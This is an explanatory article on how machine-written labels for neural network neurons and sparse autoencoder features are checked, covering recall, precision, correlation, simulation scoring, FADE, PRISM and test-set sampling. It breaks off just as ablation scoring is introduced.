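# Checking automatically generated labels for neural network features: human raters and simulation scoring

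## What feature labels are and why they need checking

A feature label is a short phrase in ordinary language that describes what makes one component of a neural network active, such as "text in Arabic script" or "days of the week". Labels come from interpretability research, which tries to explain how neural networks arrive at their outputs. People used to write them after inspecting components one at a time, but language models now write most of them. Papers also call these labels "explanations", "descriptions" or "interpretations".

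Researchers also act on labels. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons partly by their machine-written labels, then used those neurons to detect harmful text and steer a model's behaviour. If a label is wrong, a detector built on it flags the wrong text.

### From activations to a label

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each of its layers computes a long list of numbers for each token. A neuron is one unit in a layer. Its activation is the number it outputs for a given input, such as a token or, in a vision model, an image.

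"Feature" is the wider term, covering neurons and also the directions that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds. An SAE is a small second network that learns to rewrite a model's internal state as a sum of a few active features out of a great many. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, write the idea as

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

where $x$ is the list of neuron activations, $d_i$ is the direction belonging to feature $i$, $f_i(x)$ is that feature's activation and $b$ is a constant offset. For almost every feature $f_i(x)$ is zero on any given token. They built SAEs because single neurons looked hard to label: one neuron in their small model was active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. How common such mixtures really are is now in dispute, since Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026),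 estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in one language model have one main job (counting positive and negative activations separately), and Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found a neuron contributing two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

Neurons and SAE features go through much the same labelling pipeline, which according to van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, underlies most current evaluations of how interpretable SAEs are. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, give a typical version:

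1. Run the model over a large body of text, in their case 10 million tokens, and record every feature's activation at every token.
2. For each feature, pick 40 passages of 32 tokens in which it is active. Put markers around the active tokens, list how strong each activation was, and give the passages to a language model, the explainer, with a request for a concise description of the pattern. The answer is the label.
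3. Give the label and a fresh set of passages to a language model acting as the scorer, and measure how well it can tell from the label alone where the feature is active. A scorer can predict a strength for every token (simulation), sort whole passages into active and inactive (detection), or check whether the marked tokens are the right ones (fuzzing).

The fresh passages in step 3 are held-out examples, meaning inputs the explainer did not receive. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) insist on this separation in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* because a label can by chance fit the forty passages used to write it and fit no others.

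Labeling errors can arise well before scoring. Paulo and colleagues found that 15% of the features in one SAE with 131,000 features were never active in their 10 million tokens, so the explainer had no examples from which to label them. With text closer to the SAE's training data, only 1% were inactive. When the explainer received only a feature's strongest activations, it wrote concise labels that missed the weaker ones. Passages from the whole range of strengths led to labels that covered more cases but were sometimes too vague to mean much.

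### Too broad and too narrow

In 2024, the research group EleutherAI gave the example of a feature that is active on the word "stop" when it follows "don't" or "won't". The example goes back to a real neuron that Leo Gao found during the project described in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023). The neuron was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", and Gao noticed that the machine-written labels were too broad.

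An explainer can easily go wrong here in two directions. "The word *stop*" covers every case in which the feature is active, along with a great many in which it isn't. "*Stop* after *don't*" covers only true cases but leaves out every "won't stop". Two measures separate these errors:

- **Recall** is the share of inputs activating the feature that the label fits.
- **Precision** is the share of inputs fitting the label that activate the feature.

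Suppose a text of one million tokens contains "stop" 1,000 times, of which 60 come after "don't", 40 after "won't", and 900 elsewhere ("bus stop", "stop it"). The feature is active on 100 tokens.

| Label | Tokens it fits | Recall | Precision | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the word *stop*" | 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| "*stop* after *don't*" | 60 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| "*stop* after *don't* or *won't*" | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

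The last column is the Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two lists of numbers rise and fall together. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation. One list, $a$, holds the feature's activation on each of $n$ inputs. The other, $c$, holds a number for how well the label fits each input, or how active the label implies the feature should be:

$$r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{(a_i - \mu_a)(c_i - \mu_c)}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_c}$$

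Here $\mu$ is a list's mean and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation. The table treats each entry in both lists as yes or no. For a feature this rare, the correlation is then very close to the square root of precision times recall, so either kind of error lowers it. With real activation strengths, the correlation is also higher when a label separates strong activations from weak ones.

Bricken and colleagues measured all of this for an SAE feature that they labelled as Arabic script. (They define their terms from the feature's side, so they call recall "specificity" and precision "sensitivity".) Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens and 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active, so the label's recall was 81%. The correlation across 40 million tokens was 0.74. Recall ranged from 25% where the feature was barely active to 98% where its activation exceeded 5, so the same label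 can look poor or excellent depending on how weak an activation is counted.

It also depends on the test passages. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) reports that a label covering every instance of "stop" earned a high score for the "don't stop" neuron, because the scoring method of the time gave heavy weight to recall. The method mixed passages on which a neuron was most active with randomly drawn text. In the invented corpus above, "stop" outside the right context appears less than once in a thousand tokens, so a few random passages will probably include no case that shows the label is too broad. Gao and colleagues expect the problem to worsen as SAEs grow and their features become more specific.

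Newer results need the same care. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had AI agents write labels for neurons in a current model, and a judge model using those labels could tell whether a neuron would be active in a passage with 95% accuracy. The comparison was with random text, though, and against random text "the word *stop*" would do about as well as the correct label. (Tigges and colleagues ran harder tests as well, among them predicting activations token by token.)

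A label can score highly and still be a poor guide to when a neuron activates. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 neurons whose machine-written labels had scored at least 0.8 out of 1, which put them in the top 0.6% of the collection. They wrote sentences containing words that fitted each label, and searched a large corpus for other words that activated the neuron. Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50, meaning that about a third of the inputs that should have activated the neuron according to its label didn't, and half of the inputs that did activate it fell outside the label.

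### Why there is no answer key

Checking a label is not simple, because one of the two lists in the correlation formula depends on judgement. Anyone with the model can compute the activations exactly, but a person or machine has to judge whether each passage fits the label.

Oikarinen and colleagues put 19 published evaluation methods into one mathematical form and found that they differ considerably in how they judge whether a concept is present in an input. Some ask several people and record the share who agree that it is. Others rely on a dataset that people annotated earlier, or use a model's prediction in place of human judgement. Others have a model generate new inputs to match the label and assume, without checking, that they do.

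Feature labels are written in ordinary language, so they can be ambiguous. For example, it is unclear whether "won't ever stop" or "do not stop" fits the label "*stop* after *won't*". Huang and colleagues had this problem with the label "years between 2000 and 2003", which may or may not include the end years. They chose to include them, and remarked that explanations of this kind often need explanations of their own. Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues features and their labels, lists two machine-written labels for a single SAE feature in the small language model GPT-2: "instances of the word 'stop' in various contexts" and "phrases related to stopping or cessation". A sentence about a ceasefire fits only the second label, while "bus stop" fits the first and arguably not the second. Two careful raters given different labels would therefore mark different passages, and even two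 raters given the second label might disagree about "bus stop".

A short program can check some labels. For example, it can tell whether a token is in Arabic script, because Arabic characters occupy fixed blocks in Unicode, the standard that assigns numbers to characters. Bricken and colleagues chose the Arabic script feature partly for this reason, and they acknowledge that a similar program for, say, text about fantasy games would be difficult to write. Most labels are similarly hard to check with a program, so a human or a model has to judge them. The score then depends on both the label and the judge, and a correct label can score poorly because the judge is weak.

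### Fit, interpretability and function

"Is this label any good?" can mean three different things, and the literature doesn't always keep them apart.

Recall, precision and correlation measure how well one label fits one feature on a set of inputs.

**Is the feature interpretable?** A label may score badly because the feature has no short description or because the explainer missed a simple pattern, and the low score looks the same in both cases. When OpenAI announced its GPT-2 labels in 2023, it said that a neuron might represent many distinct concepts, or a single concept that people have no word for. Every short label for such a feature will score badly, and Paulo and colleagues regard that as the correct outcome. But OpenAI also found that scores rose when GPT-4 thought of possible counterexamples and revised its labels, although the neurons had not changed. A high score doesn't guarantee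 that a feature is interpretable either. If a feature were active on "don't stop", closing brackets and Korean place names, a label listing all three would fit it very well, but few people would call the feature interpretable. Van der Ben and colleagues note that the field nonetheless relies mainly on label scores to judge how interpretable features are.

**Does the feature do in the model what the label suggests?** A label drawn from activating passages describes when a feature is active, but not what effect it has. In OpenAI's example, a neuron active on full stops might prompt a capital letter in the next word or add one to a count of sentences. The "stop" feature could make an "-ing" verb more likely to follow, or it could have no noticeable effect. Huang and colleagues distinguish information that a network encodes from information that it uses. When they intervened on neurons with high-scoring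 labels, they found no evidence that the neurons played the causal role the labels implied. By contrast, Bricken and colleagues found that removing the Arabic feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic-script tokens, which fits the feature's label.

The role of some features is clear only from their effects. EleutherAI describes one that was active on a mix of function words and punctuation marks. The explainer could not explain it until it received the tokens that the feature made more likely ("her", "she", "herself"). In the first part of their study, Shone and Dunlap show a neuron that pushes a model towards the word "John" in two unrelated prompts, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron's automated label doesn't mention John. Such a label may fit the activations well enough and still mislead someone who wants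 to change the model's behaviour.

A good fit doesn't guarantee that the network has learned anything. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out that SAEs and several other methods can yield plausible-looking explanations of networks with random weights.

### Too many labels to check by hand

A careful person with enough passages could settle most questions about whether a label fits one feature, but there are too many features to check them all this way. OpenAI's 2023 release covered all 307,200 neurons in the largest version of GPT-2. The vast majority of the labels were poor by OpenAI's own scoring, and Huang and colleagues reported that only about 1,700 neurons had labels that scored at least 0.8. A year later, Gao and colleagues trained an SAE on GPT-4 with 16 million features, about 7% of which were never active. An Anthropic SAE from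 the same period had 34 million features, of which 12 million were in use.

At one minute per label, enough time to read only a few passages, one person would need about two and a half working years for the GPT-2 neurons and roughly 125 for the live features of the GPT-4 SAE. In 2024, EleutherAI put the cost of machine labelling and scoring for 1.5 million GPT-2 features at $1,300 with an open model, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. To compare its machine-written labels with human ones, the group had one of its researchers write labels for 35 features.

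## Theory: which measures can tell a right label from a wrong one

Researchers score how well a label fits in many different ways, and some popular measures give a wrong label a perfect score. Oikarinen and colleagues describe these methods in a common framework called NeuronEval. It uses the two vectors from the correlation formula, the activation vector $a$ and the concept vector $c$, which has entries from 0 to 1. Testers choose the inputs and whether each entry stands for a token, a pixel or a whole passage. They also choose a source for the concept vector (people, an annotated dataset or a model) and a measure that turns the two vectors into a score. Many measures require binary entries, so testers typically count the strongest few per cent of activations as "active" and round the concept entries to 0 or 1, with 0.5 as the cutoff.

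Tests that seem unrelated differ only in these choices. SAEBench, a set of benchmarks for SAEs, is another example. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) gives SAEBench's label score as the share of passages on which a judge model correctly predicts whether the feature is active, which is accuracy.

| Test | Source of the concept vector | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Raters judge a neuron's strongest activating inputs | People | Recall |
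| Activations compared with an annotated image collection | Dataset | Intersection-over-union |
| Simulation, as Bills and colleagues ran it | Model | Correlation on a top-and-random set |
| Huang and colleagues' test of high-scoring labels | Model, partly on inputs written to fit the label | F1 |
| SAEBench | Model | Accuracy |

The scheme doesn't cover causal tests or tests that compare a label's wording with a "correct" label that a person wrote. Oikarinen and colleagues distrust these comparisons because many features have no single correct wording.

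### Rating only the strongest examples

In perhaps the most common human test, raters see the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly and judge whether the label fits each one. The score is the share of inputs they accept.

To see what this measures, sort all inputs into four groups. True positives (TP) are active inputs that the label fits, and false negatives (FN) are active inputs that it doesn't fit. False positives (FP) are inactive inputs that the label fits, and true negatives (TN) are the rest. The raters see only active inputs, so everything in front of them is either a TP or an FN, and the share they accept is

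$$\frac{TP}{TP + FN} = \text{recall}.$$

FP doesn't appear in the formula, so a label can fit any number of inactive inputs without lowering its score. Oikarinen and colleagues give the example of a neuron that is active on pictures of pets. "Animal" and "pet" both fit every picture the raters see, so both score 1. The raters never see the bears and flamingos that would show "animal" is too broad. Precision alone fails to detect labels that are too narrow, since "dog", "cat" and "pet" all have a precision of 1.

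The recall test is attractive because it saves raters time. If a feature is active on 1% of inputs, raters who had to fill in the whole concept vector would spend nearly all their time on passages that have nothing to do with the label. Oikarinen and colleagues knew of no human study that used correlation or another measure that catches both kinds of error.

### A worked example

Suppose a feature is active on 100 of 10,000 passages. A broad label fits 1,000 passages, including those 100. A narrow label fits only 20 of the 100.

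Two common measures combine recall and precision. Intersection-over-union (IoU) divides the inputs that are both active and covered by the label by those that are at least one of the two. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP+FN}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}.$$

$F_1$ equals $2\,\text{IoU}/(1+\text{IoU})$, so the two always rank labels in the same order. For yes-or-no vectors, the Pearson correlation simplifies to

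$$r = \frac{n\,TP - A\,C}{\sqrt{A(n-A)\,C(n-C)}}$$

where $n$ is the number of inputs, $A$ the number of active ones and $C$ the number that the label fits. For the broad label this gives $(10{,}000 \times 100 - 100 \times 1{,}000)/\sqrt{100 \times 9{,}900 \times 1{,}000 \times 9{,}000} \approx 0.30$.

| Measure | Broad label | Narrow label |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Precision | 0.10 | 1.00 |
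| Correlation | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| F1 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| IoU | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Accuracy | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.95 | 0.60 |

Correlation, F1 and IoU give both labels low scores. Accuracy gives both high scores, but a label that fits nothing would also get 0.99, because 99% of the passages are inactive. Balanced accuracy was meant to fix this, and it gives the narrow label a low score. But it gives the broad label 0.95, even though nine out of ten passages that the label fits don't activate the feature.

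Correlation, F1 and IoU are all higher for the narrow label here, but that label isn't necessarily more useful. Someone screening text for danger might well choose the broad label and accept the false alarms. A combined score shows that a label is wrong, but recall and precision are needed to show whether it is too narrow or too broad.

### The missing labels and extra labels tests

Oikarinen and colleagues checked 18 measures by damaging a good label on purpose and seeing whether the score fell. Their procedure runs as follows:

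1. Take a neuron with a known concept, so that the concept vector is right, and compute the score. (For neurons in hidden layers, they used the dataset class that matched best.)
2. For the missing labels test, switch each positive entry in the concept vector to 0 with a probability of one half. The label is now too narrow, like "black cat" for a neuron that is active on all cats.
3. For the extra labels test, start again from the correct vector and switch random zeros to 1 until the label fits about twice as many inputs. The label is now too broad, like "animal" for a dog neuron.
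4. Compute the score again, and count the neuron as a success if the score fell by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1.
5. Pass the measure if it succeeds on more than 90% of neurons in both tests.

They ran both tests on real neurons from image classifiers and GPT-2, and on simulated neurons whose activations match a concept perfectly.

AUC is the chance that a random input that activates the feature fits the label better than a random input that doesn't, with ties counting half. Inverse AUC is the chance that an input that fits the label activates the feature more strongly than one that doesn't fit. AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve. Spearman correlation compares ranks instead of values, and cosine similarity is correlation without subtracting the means.

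| Result | Measures |
|---|---|
| Pass | Correlation, cosine similarity, AUPRC, F1, IoU |
| Fail on labels that are too narrow | Precision, inverse AUC, inverse balanced accuracy, difference in mean activation |
| Fail on labels that are too broad | Recall, AUC, balanced accuracy, correlation on a top-and-random set |
| Fail on both | Accuracy, Spearman correlation (on either kind of test set) |
| Unclear | Inverse AUPRC, weighted pointwise mutual information |

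Most of the failures come from rare concepts. Take a simulated neuron that is active on a share $\gamma$ of all inputs, and double its label at random. The label now has as many false positives as true positives, so F1 drops from 1 to 2/3 whatever $\gamma$ is. Balanced accuracy drops by only

$$\frac{\gamma}{2(1-\gamma)}$$

because it spreads the false positives over the whole mass of inactive inputs. At $\gamma = 0.1$ the drop is 0.056, which is small but visible. At $\gamma = 0.001$ it is 0.0005, even though half of what the label fits is wrong. For SAE features, such rarity is normal.

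Newer tests can have the same weakness. In *Beyond Token Scale* (2026), a judge model checks four active and four inactive passages against the label. The score is the harmonic mean of the share of active passages it matches to the label and the share of inactive passages it rejects. The broad label in the worked example wrongly fits 900 of the 9,900 inactive passages, or one in eleven. If the four inactive passages are drawn at random, there is about a 68% chance that none of them fits the label, in which case even a flawless judge would give it a perfect score.

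Real labels may not go wrong at random, so Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the extra labels test with real broader categories from WordNet, a dictionary of word relations. The measures that had passed still passed, and balanced accuracy still failed, although it now detected the error for 65% of neurons instead of none.

Passing both tests is a minimum requirement. Cosine similarity passes, but adding the same constant to all of a neuron's activations makes it unreliable, which is a good reason to prefer correlation. Correlation also did best when the group compared how well measures rank a neuron's known concept above wrong ones, averaging 0.88 out of 1, against 0.67 for recall and 0.66 for correlation on a top-and-random set. However, most of those neurons were in a model's output layer, and hidden features may behave differently.

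### Choosing the inputs

Correlation passes on a full dataset but fails on a top-and-random set, as the worked example shows. If we draw 25 of the active passages and 25 passages at random, the broad label fits all of the active ones and two or three of the random ones, so its correlation rises from 0.30 to about 0.90. If the narrow label fits a fifth of the active passages drawn, its correlation is about 0.33. The sampling has reversed the ranking of the two labels and given a bad label a high score.

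Drawing every passage at random doesn't work either. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, describe a feature that is active on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, about 0.01% of tokens. A random test set will probably contain neither, in which case it can't test the label. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest oversampling strong activations, then weighting the results so that each kind of item counts in proportion to how common it is in the full data.

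Even then, the better measures need more data than accuracy does. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) derives limits on how far a measured score can be from its true value. Accuracy needs the least data because every input counts towards it, but it is also one of the least informative measures. Recall depends only on the inputs that activate the feature, and precision only on those that the label fits. By the paper's formulas, measured accuracy in the worked example is within 0.014 of its true value with 95% confidence, recall within 0.14, and the narrow label's precision within 0.30. These are worst-case bounds, so typical errors are smaller.

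Some testers have a model write passages that fit the label instead of searching for rare ones. They then usually treat all ordinary text as not fitting the label, though some of it does, so the concept vector has missing labels. Huang and colleagues avoided this problem by using model-written passages to measure precision and existing text to measure recall.

*From Input to Output* (2026) has a model use the label to write passages that should activate the feature and closely related ones that shouldn't. For the feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", the label "the word *stop*" would produce passages about bus stops that fail to activate it. With the label "*stop* after *don't*", every passage written to fit the label would activate the feature, but so would a related passage containing "won't stop", which doesn't fit the label. The method can catch both errors, provided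 the model writes the right related passages.

### FADE: four measures instead of one

*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) rates the fit between a label and a feature with four scores, each from 0 to 1, so that the pattern of low scores indicates what is wrong.

| Measure | How it works | What a low value suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | A model writes passages from the label, and the test compares their activations with those on ordinary text | The label is too imprecise to produce activating text, or simply wrong |
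| Responsiveness | A model rates ordinary passages for the label's concept, and the test compares activations on those with and without it | Passages with the concept activate the feature no more than others do |
| Purity | Using the same ratings, the test checks how many of the most strongly activating passages contain the concept | The feature also responds to other things |
| Faithfulness | The test changes the feature's activation while the model writes | The feature has little power to make the model write about the concept |

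Clarity and responsiveness both use $|2p - 1|$, where $p$ is the chance that a passage with the concept activates the feature more strongly than one without it. The absolute value gives credit to neurons that signal a concept by going negative. Purity is an average precision, computed by lowering the activation threshold step by step and averaging the share of passages above it that contain the concept. It is closer to recall, as defined earlier, than to precision, because it falls when active passages don't fit the label.

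One feature in the study responded to the expression "under someone's belt", but its label was just "belt". Responsiveness and purity were high because the label was close to correct. Clarity was low because a model asked to write about belts doesn't usually produce that idiom. Another feature responded strongly to "each" and to many unrelated words, which lowered clarity and purity.

The worked example gives similar patterns. Over all 10,000 passages, with ties counting half, the broad label has a responsiveness of 0.10 and a purity of 0.19, while the narrow label has a responsiveness of 0.99 and a purity of 0.20. Low values on both measures suggest that the label is too broad, and Puri and colleagues interpret them the same way. They take low purity alone as a sign that the feature has several meanings, but a label that is too narrow for a feature with one meaning gives the same result.

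The extra measures reveal faults that a single score misses. Puri and colleagues examined labels for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model, and found many with high simulation scores but low purity. The 10% of labels with the best simulation scores were only slightly better than average on clarity and responsiveness, and worse on purity. In Gemma 2, another open model, labels for SAE features had higher purity than labels for neurons (0.69 against 0.61) but lower clarity (0.57 against 0.67). Clarity fell further, to 0.46, when the SAE had 65,000 features instead of about 16,000. Puri and colleagues suspect that larger SAEs divide concepts so finely that explainers have difficulty putting them into words.

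### Features with several meanings

Suppose a feature is active on five unrelated things, each equally often. A label that correctly names one of them fits 20 of every 100 active passages. This is the narrow label from the worked example, with a correlation of 0.45, and better wording for that one meaning will not raise the correlation. A label that listed all five would be acceptable under FADE. But if an explainer is given only a few top examples, they may not include all five.

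*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) gives each feature several labels instead of one. PRISM collects 1,000 text excerpts from the top 1% of a feature's activations, spread evenly across that range. It converts each excerpt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then uses these lists to sort the excerpts into five clusters. A language model labels each cluster from the 20 excerpts that activate the feature most. The closer the five labels are in meaning, the more likely the feature is to have a single meaning. For one neuron in GPT-2 XL that OpenAI had listed as possibly having a single meaning, PRISM returned labels about quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles.

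Kopf and colleagues scored each label by having a model write text for it and measuring how well the neuron's activations separated that text from control text, where 0.5 is chance. On GPT-2 XL, the best of PRISM's five labels averaged 0.85, against 0.64 for the single labels from Bills and colleagues. That comparison favours PRISM, because the best of five attempts will usually beat one. When they gave neurons labels from other neurons, the best of five still reached 0.65. The average PRISM label also scored 0.65, about the same as the older single labels. So PRISM finds at least one good label per neuron more often than chance would predict, but these results don't show that all five are good. The score is also a form of inverse AUC, which doesn't fall when a label covers only part of a feature. A better test would join the five labels with "or" into a single label and compute F1 or correlation.

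The number of meanings found for a feature may also be unreliable. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), a survey, notes that a feature may represent different concepts at different activation strengths, and PRISM looks only at the top 1%. A neuron that seems to have several meanings may also just be detecting one word, such as "bank" in text about both rivers and savings. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) tested neurons on words with several senses and found that, for neurons flagged as having many meanings, about 57% of the pairs of activating inputs shared a word form.

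Features with several meanings can also distort the average interpretability score for a whole SAE. Across hundreds of SAEs, Zhang and Wang found that the features contributing most to the total activation were systematically less interpretable. An average that counts every feature equally therefore overstates how interpretable these features are.

### One label, many features

Different features can also share the same label. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 SAE features that experts had labelled by hand and found only 235 different labels. "Plural nouns" alone covered 101 features, across 18 layers and two models.

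All of those labels may be right. Every measure above compares a label with one feature's activations, so "plural nouns" can score well on all 101 features. Sharing a label becomes a problem when someone uses it to pick out a particular feature, for example to switch it off. The experts' notes record differences that the short labels leave out. Some of the "plural nouns" features were active mainly in algebra, and others in scientific text or code.

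McCann proposes testing a label against the features most similar to its own. A judge model sees the label and two passages, one that activates only the labelled feature and one that activates only a similar feature, and picks the passage that fits the label better. A label that is equally true of both features scores about 0.5, however well it does on ordinary tests. McCann didn't run the test, but estimates that comparing each feature with eight others, using four pairs of passages for each, would take roughly 32 times as much compute as an ordinary detection score.

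## Simulation scoring: predicting activations from the label

To compute a correlation, a tester needs a numerical prediction, based on the label, of how active the feature will be on each token. Bills and colleagues used GPT-4, a language model, as a simulator to make these predictions. It reads the label and a piece of text and predicts the neuron's activation on each token, without access to the neuron itself. If the predictions rise and fall with the real activations, the label probably contains information about when the neuron is active.

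### The procedure

Bills and colleagues labelled neurons in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. As Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, describe it, the work started with 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens each from the model's training data. After recording the activations on these excerpts, they took four steps for each neuron:

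1. Take the five excerpts with the highest activations. Convert the activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10, pair each token with its number, and give the list to GPT-4, which writes the label.
2. Give GPT-4 the label and some new excerpts with the activations hidden. The prompt explains the scale, says that most activations will be 0 and includes a few solved examples.
3. For each token, read off how probable GPT-4 considers each number from 0 to 10, and take the average weighted by those probabilities.
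4. Put the tokens from all the test excerpts into one list and compute the correlation between predicted and real activations. This is the simulation score.

Written out, the prediction in step 3 is

$$\hat a_t = \frac{\sum_{k=0}^{10} k\,p_t(k)}{\sum_{k=0}^{10} p_t(k)}$$

where $p_t(k)$ is the probability that the simulator gives to the number $k$ for token $t$. The denominator removes any probability that went to something other than a valid number. If the simulator gives 0 a probability of 0.6, 8 a probability of 0.3 and 10 a probability of 0.1, the predicted activation is 3.4. Taking only the likeliest number would give 0 and throw away the simulator's suspicion that the neuron might be active.

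There are two ways to collect the probabilities. In token-by-token prediction, each token gets its own prompt, which contains the text up to that point and asks for the last token's activation, so a 64-token excerpt takes 64 prompts. All-at-once prediction uses a single prompt that lists every token with the word "unknown" in place of its activation. The simulator processes this prompt once without generating any text, and the tester looks up the probabilities it gave to the numbers 0 to 10 at each "unknown". Because the simulator reads from left to right, each prediction still depends only on the label and the text so far.

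Both versions need access to token probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide. Lee and colleagues couldn't get them for GPT-4 in 2023, so they used a version of GPT-3.5 as their simulator. Alternatively, the model can copy out the text and write a predicted activation after each token. This works with any chat model, but it yields a single guess per token instead of a weighted average, and it fails if the model miscopies the text.

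### A six-token example

Take the feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", and the text "Buses stop. Don't stop. Won't stop." Ignoring punctuation and counting each word as one token, suppose the activations and predictions are as follows:

| | Buses | stop | Don't | stop | Won't | stop | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 4 | |
| Predicted from "*stop* after *don't*" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.88 |
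| Predicted from "the word *stop*" | 0 | 6 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 6 | 0.84 |

The real activations have a mean of 2, and their squared deviations from it sum to 56. For the narrow label, the predictions' squared deviations sum to 83.3 and the products of the paired deviations sum to 60, so the score is $60/\sqrt{56 \times 83.3} \approx 0.88$. The broad label's products also sum to 60, but its predictions' squared deviations sum to 91.3, so its score is $60/\sqrt{56 \times 91.3} \approx 0.84$. Here the false alarm on "Buses stop" lowers the score slightly more than missing the weaker real activation does.

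The narrow label's prediction of 10 is too high, since the real value is 8, but this makes no difference. If we multiply every prediction by a positive number $\alpha$ and add a constant $\beta$, the constant drops out when we subtract the mean, and $\alpha$ cancels:

$$r(a,\,\alpha\hat a+\beta)=\frac{\alpha\sum_i (a_i-\mu_a)(\hat a_i-\mu_{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\mu_a)^2}\;\cdot\;\alpha\sqrt{\sum_i(\hat a_i-\mu_{\hat a})^2}}=r(a,\hat a).$$

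Predictions of 0, 0, 0, 5, 0, 0 or 3, 3, 3, 13, 3, 3 would also score 0.88. Bills and colleagues included a calibration step, which fits a straight line to convert predictions from the 0-to-10 scale to the neuron's own scale. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) points out that this step can't change the correlation as long as the line slopes upwards. Calibration matters only when the predictions replace the real activations, as in the ablation test below.

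The score is protected only against straight-line changes to the predictions. Suppose a different simulator is given the broad label, and its predictions are proportional to the squares of the old ones: 0, 36, 0, 100, 0, 36. The middling values are now lower relative to the highest. The order of the predictions is the same, but the score rises from 0.84 to 0.92. Squaring the narrow label's predictions leaves its score at 0.88, because they take only two values. The broad label therefore scores higher than the narrow one, although neither label has changed.

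### Random-only and top-and-random tests

Bills and colleagues reported scores on random excerpts alone and on top-and-random sets, which include some of the excerpts that activate the neuron most strongly. The lecture notes *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) give two reasons for using the mixed sets. A small random sample may contain hardly any activations to predict. Testing mainly on the strongest activations also shows how well the method might work if each neuron had only one meaning.

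OpenAI's published sets have ten excerpts per neuron, five of them top-activating. Such sets favour broad labels unless the random text happens to show that a label is too broad. In the six-token example, only "Buses stop" shows this. Without those two tokens, the narrow label scores 0.87 and the broad one 0.99. EleutherAI criticised this preference for recall. A simulator can also get part of a top-and-random score just by distinguishing the active excerpts from the random ones, without finding the right tokens within them.

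A test that uses only random excerpts avoids this preference but needs far more text. If a feature is active on one token in 10,000, ten excerpts of 64 tokens would contain an active token only about 6% of the time. When they contain none, the correlation is undefined.

### What OpenAI found in 2023

The scores were low, averaging about 0.15 according to later papers. OpenAI took a score of 0.8 to mean that a label accounts for most of a neuron's top-activating behaviour. Over 1,000 neurons reached that score, but most of them were not very interesting, and GPT-4 failed to explain many interesting neurons.

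Scores fell from the early layers to the later ones. They also depended on all three models involved:

- **Explainer:** more capable explainers wrote labels that scored higher, though the gains were slow, and GPT-4's labels were still worse than people's.
- **Simulator:** larger simulators made better predictions but didn't reach human performance.
- **Subject model:** scores dropped sharply as the model under study got larger. OpenAI suggested that later layers may simply be harder to explain.

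OpenAI also raised scores by training models with a different activation function, the rule that turns a neuron's input into its output. This changed the neurons themselves, so the original lower scores were at least partly due to the neurons.

Bills and colleagues also looked for directions, which are weighted mixes of the neurons in a layer, that were easier to label than single neurons. They started with random weights, had GPT-4 label the resulting direction and simulate its activations, then adjusted the weights to bring the real activations closer to the predictions. They repeated these steps several times. According to Atkinson and Feucht, directions in layer 10 reached an average top-and-random score of 0.718, against 0.147 for the layer's neurons. Some of that gain is unsurprising, because the procedure tuned the directions for high scores. But the result shows that GPT-4 could write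 and simulate high-scoring labels when given something simple enough to describe.

Lee and colleagues later found that the format of the explainer's prompt could also affect the score. The original format, a list of tokens and numbers, used about four times as many tokens as the text alone. When they instead gave GPT-3.5 the plain text followed by a list of the most active tokens, the average score on randomly chosen neurons rose from 0.096 to 0.125. With GPT-4 as the explainer, the two formats scored about the same.

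### Ablation scoring

Correlation measures whether the predictions resemble the activations. Bills and colleagues also tested whether the predictions could replace them. In ablation scoring, they ran the subject model with one neuron's activations overwritten by the simulator's predictions and measured how much the model's output changed:

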